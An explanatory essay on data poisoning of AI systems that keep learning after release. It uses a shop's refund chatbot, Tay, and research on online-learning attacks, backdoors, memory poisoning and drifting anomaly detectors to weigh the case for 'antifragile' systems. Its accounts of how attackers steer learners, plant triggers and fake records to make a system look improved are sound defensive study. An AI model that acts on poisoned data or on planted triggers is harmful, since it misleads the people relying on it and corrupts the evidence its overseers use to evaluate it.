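# Learning from failures in deployment and the risk of data poisoning

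## How a deployed system learns, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone supplies or alters some of the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the system learns what the attacker wants. If a developer trains a model once on a fixed dataset, the attacker can only do this before training ends. But many systems keep learning after release from the complaints, errors and attacks they encounter, so attackers can still poison them then. Some researchers even hope to build antifragile systems, which improve through shocks (failures, attacks, surprises and changes of conditions), whereas robust systems only withstand them.

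A standard early example is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Tay began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The company first said that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). Its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

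Neither statement explains how Tay learned, and outside accounts conflict. Any user who told Tay to "repeat after me" could make it post whatever came next. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, drew on tens of thousands of tweets and attributed the objectionable ones almost entirely to dictation. On his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, blamed poor software testing for leaving the feature in a set of hand-written chatbot rules. If these accounts are right, Tay learned little or nothing from the users who abused it.

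Reason (2016) held that Tay also drew on the racist remarks users dictated when it answered other people. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS, agrees. According to its case study, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, the dictated remarks skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay later repeated such language to innocent users without prompting. Tay did give some offensive replies that nobody had dictated, but they are weak evidence that it learned from users, because Microsoft had built Tay from public data and the sentences could have come from there. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversation, and users dictated much of its worst output, but whether the dictated words changed its later answers is unsettled. The episode is poisoning in the strict sense only if they did.

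### The learning loop

A system that learns in use repeats five steps: it records events, admits some of them, judges those, updates itself and acts again. For example, an online shop's support assistant, a chatbot built on a language model, might learn from complaints. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived cracked. The assistant refuses, and the customer complains.

The shop's software first *records* the conversation, the complaint, the one-star rating, the account and the order number. In the next step, *admission*, the shop decides whether this record may influence the next update. It might drop duplicates, complaints with no matching order and messages from accounts it has already blocked.

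The shop has to *judge* each admitted complaint, because customers also complain about refusals that were correct. Judging means deciding whether the assistant went wrong and what it should have done. A member of staff or a second model can do this, or the shop can trust the rating. Suppose the verdict is that a photograph of the damage should have been enough. The shop then *updates* the assistant, and the assistant *acts again*. The next customer with a cracked kettle sends a photograph and gets the money. That conversation also goes into the log, so the assistant's new behaviour shapes the data for the next round.

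Real systems often combine steps. If every one-star rating goes straight into training, the customer who gives the rating is also the judge. If MITRE's account of Tay is correct, there was no real admission step between a stranger's message and the data Tay learned from.

The update can change the model's weights, a stored memory or rule, or an external filter. Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Changing them can alter answers to questions that nobody complained about, and staff cannot read or delete the change as they would a line of text. The shop can instead store a memory or a rule, such as "offer a refund when the customer sends a photograph of the damage", which the model reads before it answers. Staff can inspect and delete such a note, but it takes effect at once, without a training run. An external filter is a separate program that screens requests before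 they reach the assistant or answers before they reach the customer. Changing the filter changes the behaviour customers see without changing the assistant.

### Fooling a system and changing it

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for the vocabulary of attacks. Its current edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model gives the wrong output. A poisoning attack happens during training and changes the model itself. A NIST news release illustrates evasion with markings on a stop sign that make an autonomous car read it as a speed limit sign. Its example of poisoning is slipping so much foul language into conversation records that a chatbot treats it as ordinary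 talk with customers.

A customer at the shop might word a request so cleverly that the assistant pays an undeserved refund. This fools the assistant once, but it stays the same for the next customer. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues class such tricks as prompting attacks, or as indirect prompt injection when the attacker hides the instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. If a customer's complaints instead teach the assistant to pay undeserved refunds, its behavior changes for everyone.

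A learning loop weakens the division between training and use, because inputs the system receives in use later become training data. The clever request goes into the log with all the others. If the shop's judge marks it as well handled, a single act of evasion becomes poisoning, perhaps without the customer intending it.

Stored memories also fit the definition poorly. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count any attack on a model's training or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) as poisoning, and a note in a memory file involves neither. MITRE lists the two separately. Its *Poison AI Model* entry covers manipulated weights, while *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers prompts that get instructions or preferences into the memory of an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by taking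 actions. The word "poisoning" fits both because both change behaviour persistently, unlike a trick that works once.

Repetition gives the attacker a further advantage, the chance to watch the system change and adjust. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed this for online learning, in which a model updates on data that arrive one batch after another. Their attacker intercepts each batch and shifts its labels, the answers the model trains on, some way from the truth towards a false target. Larger shifts cost the attacker more, at a rate *C*. For a simple linear model and very large batches, the attacker's best policy leaves the learner a fraction

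*d* = 1 / (1 + *C*)

of the way from the truth to the target. Now let the target be the exact opposite of the truth, so that every yes should become a no. At *C* = 2 the learner has moved a third of the way and still answers every question correctly. Once *C* falls below 1 it has passed the halfway point, and it answers every question wrongly. In this idealised case accuracy gives no warning before it collapses, and Margiotta and colleagues saw a similarly steep drop in a real classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) trained on handwritten digits.

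Updating in large batches also reduces the attacker's influence. With *C* = 1 again and an attacker who plans only one step ahead, the learner moves on average three-quarters of the way to the attacker's target if it updates after every item, and about halfway if it updates on very large batches. The attacker in this model can change every label in the stream, which few users of a product could do, so the result is better treated as a reason for caution about instant updates than as an estimate of what a customer could achieve.

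### What the attacker is after

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by their objective. An integrity attack makes the system produce wrong or harmful outputs that the attacker has chosen. For example, the assistant could learn to approve refunds on one seller's goods, whatever the evidence. An availability attack makes the system useless to other people. Enough false reports of refund fraud might teach the assistant to refuse every claim, even from customers with cracked kettles.

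Availability attacks are easier to notice than integrity attacks because they damage performance broadly, which lowers ordinary measures of a model's accuracy. However, the boundary between the two is less clear than their definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack on detectors that guard industrial plants as an availability attack, but it causes real attacks to go undetected, which looks more like a failure of integrity.

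Unlike general damage of this sort, a backdoor is learned misbehaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the first demonstration on image classifiers, in 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attackers had chosen. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class and handled the rest normally. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* likewise describes a weakness that enters during training and becomes active later. For the support assistant, the trigger could be an odd phrase in a complaint, and tests without that phrase would miss the backdoor.

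In the classic version, the attacker must act twice, once to plant an association between a trigger and the misbehaviour, and once to present the trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that need only the first step. The trigger can be a subject, such as politics, and ordinary users then set off the misbehaviour by asking about it.

### What the attacker can touch

Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. With a learning loop, outsiders gain some of that control. The four most important powers they can gain are described below, from weakest to strongest.

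1. *Using the product.* The attacker writes to the assistant like any customer. The NIST taxonomy calls this query access and associates it mainly with prompting attacks and the theft of information. Where conversations feed the next update, it is also a limited power to write training data.
2. *Rating the answers.* A rating reaches the judging step, so the attacker now supplies a verdict along with the content. Without this power an attacker has to rely on clean-label poisoning, in which every example carries a label that somebody else assigned or that a human checker would accept.
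3. *Planting content the system will read.* Product reviews, web pages and shared documents can reach the assistant during other people's conversations. In NIST's terms this is resource control, and the attacker need not be a customer at all.
4. *Editing the training data.* The attacker inserts or changes records directly, past the admission and judging steps. This may take a break-in or an accomplice on the staff, though not always: some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace what they hold.

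An attacker who controls the weights or the training code has more power still and needs no learning loop. The powers are ordered by how much each controls, which is not simply the order of danger, since the first power costs almost nothing and every customer has it. Vassilev and colleagues list three real incidents, involving Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. All three began near the bottom of the scale. By their account, the attackers in each case prepared their material after the system's release and relied on it to keep updating.

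### Real failures and staged ones

Suppose the shop receives two hundred complaints about cracked kettles in one week. A new courier may be dropping parcels, in which case the assistant should quickly learn to give refunds. Or a group of people may have noticed that complaints influence the assistant, and may want refunds for undamaged kettles. The words, ratings and photographs in the log can be much the same in both cases. The central difficulty for any system of this kind is learning from genuine complaints without letting people manipulate it with false ones.

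Studying the data more closely does not remove the difficulty. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Training is meant to make a model learn links between phrases and outcomes, whoever put the phrases there. The same research shows that if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, a defender can find the samples that carry it and remove them, but an attacker who knows the defender is relying on that assumption has a reason to violate it.

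Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on live readings, because a plant's normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept the readings that will accompany a real attack. But if the operators stop retraining, the detector will no longer match the plant's normal signals as they change.

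Much of the evidence that could separate the two cases is outside the text of the complaint. The shop can check who sent it, whether twenty accounts share one owner and whether the courier's own records show breakages. These facts are part of the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and who could have influenced it. At the admission step, the shop has to use this evidence, which is usually incomplete, to decide whether to train on the complaints. It may admit the staged complaints and train its assistant to pay fraudsters, or it may reject the genuine complaints along with the staged ones, in which case the assistant will keep refusing people whose kettles arrived broken.

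## The case for systems that improve through shocks

The shop could avoid this choice by not letting its assistant learn from customers at all. Engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries took this approach in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a study of how to certify machine learning. They considered only models that finish learning before the system enters service, which they thought was a reasonable first step. Customers cannot poison such a model, but it also cannot learn from a failure its designers did not foresee, which advocates of antifragile systems consider the greater danger.

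### From Taleb's idea to engineering

Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word "antifragile" in his 2012 book of that name to describe things that gain from shocks. He argued that antifragility, rather than robustness, is the opposite of fragility, because shocks leave a robust thing unchanged. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, quotes Taleb's summary: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." The usual examples come from biology. An immune system grows stronger after exposure to a pathogen, and muscles grow under the strain of exercise. Engineers often distinguish between Taleb's terms "robust" and "resilient", calling a system robust if a shock does not affect it and resilient if it recovers afterwards.

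Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath (2018), three researchers at Ericsson, made an early attempt to build the idea into a machine. Their paper, *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, is about systems that plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A hazard is an event that throws the system off its path into some other state. A plan is fragile if a hazard can leave the system in a state from which no plan reaches the goal. A robust plan avoids every place where a hazard can strike, and a resilient plan has a fallback for each hazard it might meet. The researchers call a system antifragile if, whenever it is fragile towards certain hazards, it eventually becomes robust or resilient towards them.

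To find new plans, the system needs new actions. Mujumdar and colleagues therefore gave their robot some hidden actions, which its planner does not use until a hazard makes them necessary. In their example, a wheeled robot crosses a five-by-six grid using ordinary moves and turns. It runs into an unexpected oil spill and slides off its route. The control software identifies the oil, turns on finer position sensing and unlocks small moves and turns, and the robot uses these to get out. Later it can cope with other spills or plan a more efficient route through one, and the software could handle ice or slippery sand the same way.

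The example is an illustration, and Mujumdar and colleagues call the work preliminary and say the improvement still has to be quantified. The robot also gains no abilities beyond those its designers built in, which limits both what it can learn and what an attacker can do. Someone who pours oil on the floor can change which routes the robot avoids and which built-in actions it uses, but cannot teach it a new action.

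More recent proposals are for systems that learn with fewer restrictions. In spring 2024, researchers from universities and companies discussed them at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. In the seminar's report, *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola define antifragility as a system's ability to improve its own resilience while it runs. By this definition, an antifragile system may still handle shocks badly, as long as it is getting better at handling them.

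One group at the seminar imagined a robot that helps patients in a hospital waiting room. They proposed to record how far the number of patients served per hour departs from normal after each disturbance, and how long it takes to settle. Antifragility is then roughly the rate at which these two measures improve from one period to the next. Each period must contain enough disturbances for the comparison to be statistically meaningful. The participants did not resolve how to keep a system safe after it has changed itself, or how to test for improvement in situations nobody specified in advance.

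The best evidence that a machine can improve through shocks comes from control engineering. *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on traffic, robots and cancer treatment, and separates three sources of antifragility. The first is the shape of a system's response to its inputs. At one junction in central London, for example, delays rose faster and faster as traffic increased, which makes the junction fragile. The second is spare capacity that a system builds up in anticipation of outside disturbances. The third is a controller that steers the system towards conditions in which it benefits. In one large traffic study, such a controller made statistically significant gains as the disruptions grew larger. In another, a learning traffic controller did better than fixed signals and several more advanced methods.

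Axenie and colleagues add that whether a system counts as antifragile depends on the measure of performance, or payoff, that the researcher chooses. A traffic controller might look antifragile when judged by the average delay but fragile when judged by the longest one. Also, nobody in these studies was manipulating the traffic to influence what the controller learned.

The evidence for language models is much thinner. De la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, tested five arrangements of language-model agents on questions about banking risk. They wrote 50 clear questions and made ten harder versions of each, adding contradictions, ambiguity, excess detail and out-of-date figures. An automated judge scored the answers, and quality fell by 32 to 35 per cent in every arrangement.

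de la Chica and colleagues nevertheless describe all five as "antifragility-compatible". They used the judge's scores to estimate how much stress each arrangement had effectively experienced, and found that these estimates were more spread out than the stress they had applied. In their view, a later learning mechanism could exploit this variation. They did not test such a mechanism, so the experiment shows systems that got worse under stress and might have something to learn from it.

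### Why passing a test is not enough

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jin and Lee (2025) make the fullest case for applying the idea to AI safety. They object to testing a system against a fixed set of threats and then declaring it robust, partly because threats change. They note that new jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules) often appear within days of an update to the model's defences. Even if nothing changed, the designers' understanding of the world would be incomplete, and a certificate of robustness could make them overconfident. Jin and Lee also argue that a system that meets no new challenges can lose its ability to handle them, because its developers keep optimising it for a narrow set of tasks.

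They express the argument mathematically by separating the real environment from the perceived one. The perceived environment consists of what the developers believe about which events can happen, how likely they are and how much harm they do. Suppose the shop believes that nobody fakes photographs of broken kettles. In the environment it perceives, the best policy is to pay for every kettle that appears broken in a photograph. In the real environment some customers do fake them, and a different policy would be better. Jin and Lee define the robustness gap as

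Δ = (real value of the truly best policy) − (real value of the policy that looks best to the developers).

They call a failure a black swan, Taleb's term for a rare and severe event that nobody expected, when this gap is large.

One of their results shows why further training may not close the gap. Suppose the shop overrates its chosen policy by at least 10 points and believes it is at most 3 points better than the truly best policy. If the shop misjudges the best policy's value by at most 2 points, the chosen policy is actually at least 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 points worse than the best one. Optimising harder under the same mistaken beliefs leaves this gap in place, so the shop has to correct the beliefs.

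Jin and Lee conclude from this that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. Their theorem shows only that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs that lead to a catastrophic choice. It does not show that every developer holds such beliefs. For that claim, Jin and Lee rely on the history of attacks on machine learning. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that altered physical objects could do the same, and then that attackers could plant backdoors during training. Jin and Lee say the field thought each attack unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated it. This history is good evidence that there will be more surprises, but it cannot show how severe they will be.

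### Two loops and a measure of regret

Jin and Lee propose organising learning in two loops. The fast loop improves the system's policy within the environment as the developers currently perceive it. The slow loop revises that perception when a new attack or an unexpected event contradicts it. In the shop's fast loop, the assistant might practise refund decisions every night under the current assumptions. In the slow loop, staff would discover the faked photographs and change those assumptions. Jin and Lee describe a "community" that holds and revises these beliefs, so the system and the people responsible for it improve together.

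They measure progress by regret, the gap between how well a learner did and how well a chosen comparison policy would have done. Let Δ(*t*) be the average gap during step *t* of the slow loop. The regret after *T* steps is the average of all the gaps so far:

*R*(*T*) = (1/*T*) × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*T*)]

The system is antifragile if *R*(*T*) falls as *T* grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if *R*(*T*) rises. Jin and Lee expect few systems to keep a steady *R*(*T*) for long, because unaddressed weaknesses tend to accumulate.

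For example, each step could be a month, and the gap could be the number of claims that the assistant decides wrongly but the best policy would have decided correctly. The table shows two shops over four months.

| Month | Gap at shop A | *R*(*T*) at shop A | Gap at shop B | *R*(*T*) at shop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

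By the end, both assistants have made 20 mistakes and have a regret of 5. But regret has fallen every month at shop A and risen at shop B, so A's assistant is antifragile and B's is fragile.

Because *R*(*T*) averages over the whole past, it can be slow to show that a system is getting worse. If the monthly gaps were 8, 2, 3 and 4, regret would go from 8 to 5, then to about 4.3 and then 4.25. It would still be falling even though the gap had doubled since the second month. Anyone using the measure should therefore also look at the recent gaps.

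A more basic problem is that the definition does not mention shocks. An assistant that learned steadily from ordinary claims would also have falling regret, even in a year without attacks or surprises. Jin had offered a definition in 2024 that does connect regret with volatility, the amount by which the environment changes. It requires total regret to grow more slowly than volatility, along a curve that keeps flattening. If regret were the square root of volatility, for instance, quadrupling volatility would only double regret. But regret still rises whenever volatility does. Disorder harms such a system less than proportionally, which is a weaker property than Taleb's idea of gaining from disorder.

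Jin's advice on measurement is more useful here. Watching a system through a single history cannot show that it is antifragile, so researchers should expose it to several controlled levels of stress and compare the results. This could separate improvement caused by shocks from improvement that would have happened anyway.

Jin also addresses the objection that antifragility is mathematically impossible. Theorists have proved lower bounds on regret that no algorithm can beat. In one of these results, an adversary decides how the best action changes over time. If the changes total *V* over *T* steps, the adversary can force regret of the order of √(*T*(1 + *V*)). When *V* grows in proportion to *T*, this bound does too. The average regret per step may then fall for a while, but it cannot approach zero.

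Jin replies that real environments contain regularities, such as physical laws, which worst-case proofs ignore and a learner can exploit. This is plausible for power grids and road traffic, but less reassuring about attackers, who have a reason to break any regularity the learner depends on. Jin and Lee accept that no system will avoid every black swan and ask only that the gap shrink.

### Disruptions as vaccinations

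Jin and Lee advise developers to go beyond a fixed training set and give the system rare events and examples designed to make it fail. They also recommend using near misses, because real catastrophes are too rare for a system to learn much from. For example, a security program might analyse the logs of new kinds of attempted break-in and add them to the simulation used to train its successors. When conditions drift, the system should learn from the new data as well as fall back on a safe policy.

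Jin and Lee say that antifragile systems treat disruptions as "vaccinations" that prepare them for later and larger ones. Jin had already used the comparison in 2024, suggesting that a model trained on many attacks may learn to recognise new ones. Slides by Jin in *Robustness → Antifragility* report an experiment on data from industrial control systems. A pretrained model used recent data, along with rough labels from several weak classifiers, to detect about 85 per cent of attacks of new types without further training. The result supports the hope that a model can generalise to unfamiliar attacks. It does not show that the model improved with each attack, because a detector that never changes could achieve the same rate.

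Jin and Lee also want adaptation to be continuous and, where possible, automatic. Developers already train models on their failures, but usually in separate rounds between versions. Jin and Lee compare this to whack-a-mole, because developers fix each weakness only after someone has found it. They value red teams, people who attack a system to find its faults, but consider them too slow and too few. Ideally, a system would adapt to a new attack almost at once and protect itself against related attacks as well.

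The strongest practical argument for learning in use is that attackers can share a new trick within hours, and a system that must wait for its next version remains exposed until then. If each lesson also covered similar tricks, new weaknesses would appear less often over time. Jin and Lee point to existing projects that partly achieve this. In Adversarial NLI, a test of whether models can tell what follows from a text, researchers improved models by repeatedly collecting examples the models got wrong.

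The comparison with vaccination fits such projects better than it fits learning from live attacks. A laboratory chooses the pathogen for a vaccine, weakens it and tests the dose. Researchers who collect difficult examples have similar control over what a model learns from, but in a live attack the attacker chooses the inputs and how many to send. Jin concedes that even in deliberate tests, a safe level of stress is hard to determine, because too much is dangerous and too little teaches the system nothing. Immune systems can also learn to react to harmless substances, as in allergies, and an assistant could similarly learn from false fraud reports to refuse honest customers.

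Jin and Lee would limit systems' exposure to shocks by keeping conventional safeguards and running dangerous tests in sandboxes, which are isolated copies or simulations of the real setting. If a test has to involve real users, they recommend starting with a small group and extending the change in phases. They also acknowledge that adversaries can adapt faster than the slow loop, and that how to design antifragile methods is an open problem.

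These precautions delay adaptation, so each sandbox trial gives attackers more time to exploit a known weakness. But skipping the trial gives them more direct influence over what the system learns. Margiotta and colleagues found in their model that updating after every item increased the attacker's influence. Jin and Lee recommend both speed and caution but don't say how much of one a developer should trade for the other.

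### Falling regret on a poisoned record

To calculate regret, someone has to decide what the best policy would have been. Jin and Lee allow two standards of comparison: the true environment or the best model of it that the community can build. Nobody fully knows the true environment, so developers will usually have to use a model estimated from recorded events. An attacker who can add to the record can then change both the system and the standard used to evaluate it.

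The figures for shops A and B can show how. Suppose there is only one shop, and it decides all genuine claims correctly. Every month a gang submits ten claims for undamaged kettles, with staged photographs, and the shop records all ten as genuine. The assistant pays two of them in the first month. As it learns from the record, it pays four, then six, then eight.

The assistant's actual mistakes are the claims it paid, which rise from two in the first month to four, six and then eight, so its regret rises from 2 to 5, as it did at shop B. The record instead counts the claims it refused as mistakes. These fall from eight to six, four and then two, so the recorded regret falls from 8 to 5, as it did at shop A. The shop would therefore conclude that its assistant was antifragile, even though its monthly losses to the gang had quadrupled.

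Jin and Lee's paper names backdoors as an example of a blind spot, a kind of attack that developers failed to expect and should add to their understanding of the world. It does not consider that an attacker might corrupt the evidence on which they base that understanding. The advice to learn from adversarial examples and near misses works only if someone has recognised the attack. Jin's 2024 paper does recommend vetting training data, but the purpose is to keep out harmful, offensive or biased content, so a polite but false complaint about a broken kettle would pass.

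The best reply Jin and Lee could make is that the definition still holds and the mistake lies in the shop's estimate. If the shop compared its assistant with the best policy for the true environment, regret would rise and the assistant would count as fragile. They could add that the slow loop is meant to handle surprises such as forged complaints. Once the staff discover the fraud, they can correct the record, recalculate the past gaps and teach the assistant to check the courier's reports of breakages.

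This reply is sound, but it assumes that the staff will discover the fraud, which they cannot do from a record in which every staged claim is marked as genuine. They need evidence that the gang does not control. Jin and Lee's suggestions for measuring antifragility include simulations, in which the developers know the right answers, and they recommend outside testers in their checklist. The shop could also ask a random sample of claimants to return their kettles, inspect them and calculate regret on those claims alone. The gang could then make the assistant look good only by sending back kettles that were really broken.

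## What changes when an opponent chooses the shocks

The gang in the shop example changed what the assistant learned just by choosing which claims to send. Arguments for antifragility usually rest on shocks that nobody chooses, such as bad weather or a rise in traffic. A system can gain from these on average and still lose badly to an opponent who chooses the shocks that hurt it.

### Average gains and chosen losses

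Axenie and colleagues list the shape of a system's response among the sources of antifragility. The favourable shape is convex. The curve bends upwards, so a push in the good direction gains more than an equal push in the bad direction loses. For example, suppose a system's performance is *f*(*x*) = *x*², where *x* describes its circumstances. At *x* = 1 its performance is 1. If chance moves *x* up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, performance becomes either 1.5² = 2.25 or 0.5² = 0.25. The average is 1.25, so the system does better on average with the shocks than without them. An opponent who can pick the direction will always move *x* down, and performance will be 0.25.

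The opponent does not need to control every shock. Suppose the opponent picks the direction of a share *q* of them and chance decides the rest. Average performance is then

(1 − *q*) × 1.25 + *q* × 0.25 = 1.25 − *q*

and the benefit has gone once *q* reaches a quarter. Smaller shocks are easier to spoil. With shifts of 0.1, the random average is 1.01 and the opponent's choice gives 0.81, so a share of only 5 per cent cancels the gain. Random shocks help this system only through the curvature of its response, which matters little over short distances, whereas the opponent exploits the slope.

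At *x* = 0 the curve is flat and a shift in either direction improves performance, so the opponent cannot do harm, though performance there is already zero. Anywhere else on the curve, a test that applies random disturbances and reports the average will miss the harm an opponent could do.

### A detector that follows its data

The system in that example responds the same way every time, but a learning system changes with each shock, so an opponent can use one shock to set up the next.

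Consider a detector that represents each input as a point and accepts it if it lies within a distance *r* of a centre *c*. To keep up with gradual change, the detector moves *c* a small step towards each point it accepts. Suppose that all honest points lie at 0, and that a share *a* of the points comes from an attacker who always places them at *c* + *r*, the furthest position the detector will accept. The attacker's points pull the centre forward and the honest points pull it back. The two pulls balance when

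*a* × *r* = (1 − *a*) × *c*, which gives *c* = *a r* / (1 − *a*).

With a 10 per cent share of the points, the centre settles about 0.11 *r* from where it began. With 20 per cent it settles 0.25 *r* away, and with a third, 0.5 *r* away. The step size determines how quickly the centre gets there but not where it stops.

If the attacker supplies more than half the points, the centre moves past *r*. The honest points at 0 are then too far away, and the detector rejects them all, so the integrity attack is now also an availability attack. With no honest points to pull the centre back, the attacker can move it as far as they like.

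In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) derived the same limit of *a* / (1 − *a*) radii for a detector of this type. They first assumed that the detector always accepts honest points. They call this assumption artificial, and it hides the collapse above one half. They then dropped it and added a cut-off. If the detector begins to reject too many honest points, its operators restore a safe version and stop the updates. When the attacker's share is 10 per cent and the cut-off is 0.5 per cent false alarms, their formula gives a limit of 0.117 radii, barely above the original 0.111. The cut-off requires a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for a day, before the detector learns from them.

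Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who controls all the incoming data, the case where the detector's memory matters most. If the detector keeps only the latest *n* points, the attacker can move the centre three radii with about 3*n* points. If it keeps every point, the same shift takes at least 19*n* points, because each new point moves the centre less than the one before. Honest points also move it less and less, so a detector with a long memory is slow to follow legitimate change. They tried several rules for discarding old points, and none made the short memory safe.

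A shift of 0.11 radii could be enough to let some real attacks through. When Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers, they found that the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. By their calculation, an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack, and 10 per cent would be enough for five of the 20. They simulated one attack whose predicted threshold was 15.2 per cent. It succeeded with 16 per cent of the traffic and failed with 14.

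Generating a tenth of a busy website's traffic would be expensive. But the shop gets far fewer complaints than visits, so a few dozen accounts might supply a tenth of the complaints.

### Attackers who plan ahead

The attacker of the detector repeats a single move. Against many learners, timing also matters, because an example's influence depends on when it arrives. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies a classifier that sorts examples into two categories and updates after each one. The attacker knows the whole stream of 400 examples in advance and can alter a limited number of them. The attacker may want to spoil only the final classifier, as when developers train a product on a stream and then release it, or to cause errors throughout the stream, as when a product learns while people use it.

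Attacks that took timing into account did more damage than attacks designed for a fixed dataset or ones that only swapped labels, in tests on images of digits and footwear and on a collection of spam. The best time to attack depended on the learning rate, which is the size of each update. When the rate fell quickly, the first few examples largely determined the classifier, and the attacks concentrated on them. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream. Learners with a quickly falling rate were the most vulnerable. If a shop let its assistant make large updates just after launch and small ones later, the first customers to complain would therefore have the most influence on it.

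Wang and Chaudhuri recommend that no version of a model depend heavily on a few examples. They suggest using the average of recent versions, though they did not test how well this resists attack. They also found that damaging the final classifier is easier than damaging performance over the whole stream.

Real attackers cannot see future data, but this may be only a small disadvantage. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats poisoning as a control problem. The attacker sees each data point as it arrives and can alter it before the learner sees it. The attacker is penalised more for larger alterations, and also for as long as the learner is far from the attacker's target. In one test, the data came from two clusters centred on −1 and +1. The learner started with estimates of −2 and +2 and would normally have moved inwards, but the attacker wanted to drive it outwards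 to −3 and +3. The table gives the attacker's total penalty over 500 points, with later penalties discounted.

| Attacker's method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Alter nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimise the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Plan ahead using estimates of future data | 1,265 |
| Follow a policy learned in advance by trial and error | 1,267 |
| Know all future data | 1,256 |

The attackers who planned ahead made large changes to the data at the start, then needed only small ones to hold the learner in place. Operators who start checking their data late would therefore see only the small changes, which are the hardest to notice. In experiments on ten real datasets, planning worked as well as full knowledge of the future in all seven cases where the attacker had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by not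 knowing how the data are generated. For data drawn from a finite set, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations.

The short-sighted attacker did badly in these tests, but Margiotta and colleagues found that an attacker who looks one step ahead can do nearly as well as one with full foresight. Their attacker gives the next step a large weight to account for all the later effects of the alteration, and tunes that weight on earlier data. Effective attacks then take much less computation.

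Their analysis also shows that large batches protect a learner only if the attacker shifts every label in a batch by the same amount. If the attacker adjusts each label separately, the learner moves as far on average as it would when updating on single items, whatever the batch size.

Limiting the share of data within the attacker's reach is more effective. If the attacker can alter only a fraction *ρ* of each large batch, the attacker's cost in effect rises from *C* to *C*/*ρ*, and the learner ends up

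*d* = 1 / (1 + *C*/*ρ*)

of the way to the target. At *C* = 0.5, an attacker who can reach every label moves the learner two-thirds of the way. If the target is the opposite of the truth, every answer is then wrong. An attacker who can reach a fifth of the labels moves it only 29 per cent of the way, and every answer is still right. The formula assumes that the attacker ignores the untouched labels and does not push harder to compensate for them, so it may overstate the protection.

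### When filters work

Margiotta and colleagues gave their learner no defences. Most real systems have at least a simple filter that discards abnormal-looking data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when four standard filters can stop an attacker who is trying to steer the learner towards a particular classifier.

Their learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example pushes the weights in a direction that depends on its features and label. The attacker therefore needs examples that pass the filter and push the weights towards the target.

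The simplest filter rejects examples whose overall size is above a limit. It always fails because the attacker can still choose their direction. Wang and colleagues proved that the attacker can come within a distance *ε* of the target using a number of examples proportional to log(1/*ε*), so each halving of the distance takes about the same number of examples. A tighter limit reduces the effect of each poisoned example, but it also discards more legitimate ones.

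The other three filters can make the target unreachable, however many examples the attacker sends. One has someone else label the attacker's examples. Another compares each example with its class average. The third, Slab, measures how far an example is from its class average along the line joining the two class averages. These filters succeed if they are strict enough to rule out every push towards the target. They fail as quickly as the size limit if they accept examples that point straight at the target, including very small ones. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the details.

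Slab did best in experiments on four datasets. According to the theory, it could rule out poisoning altogether while still accepting 70 to 80 per cent of honest examples. Slab and the comparison with class averages both need a clean set of examples to calculate those averages. A version that recalculated them from live data would be vulnerable to the same gradual pull as the moving detector.

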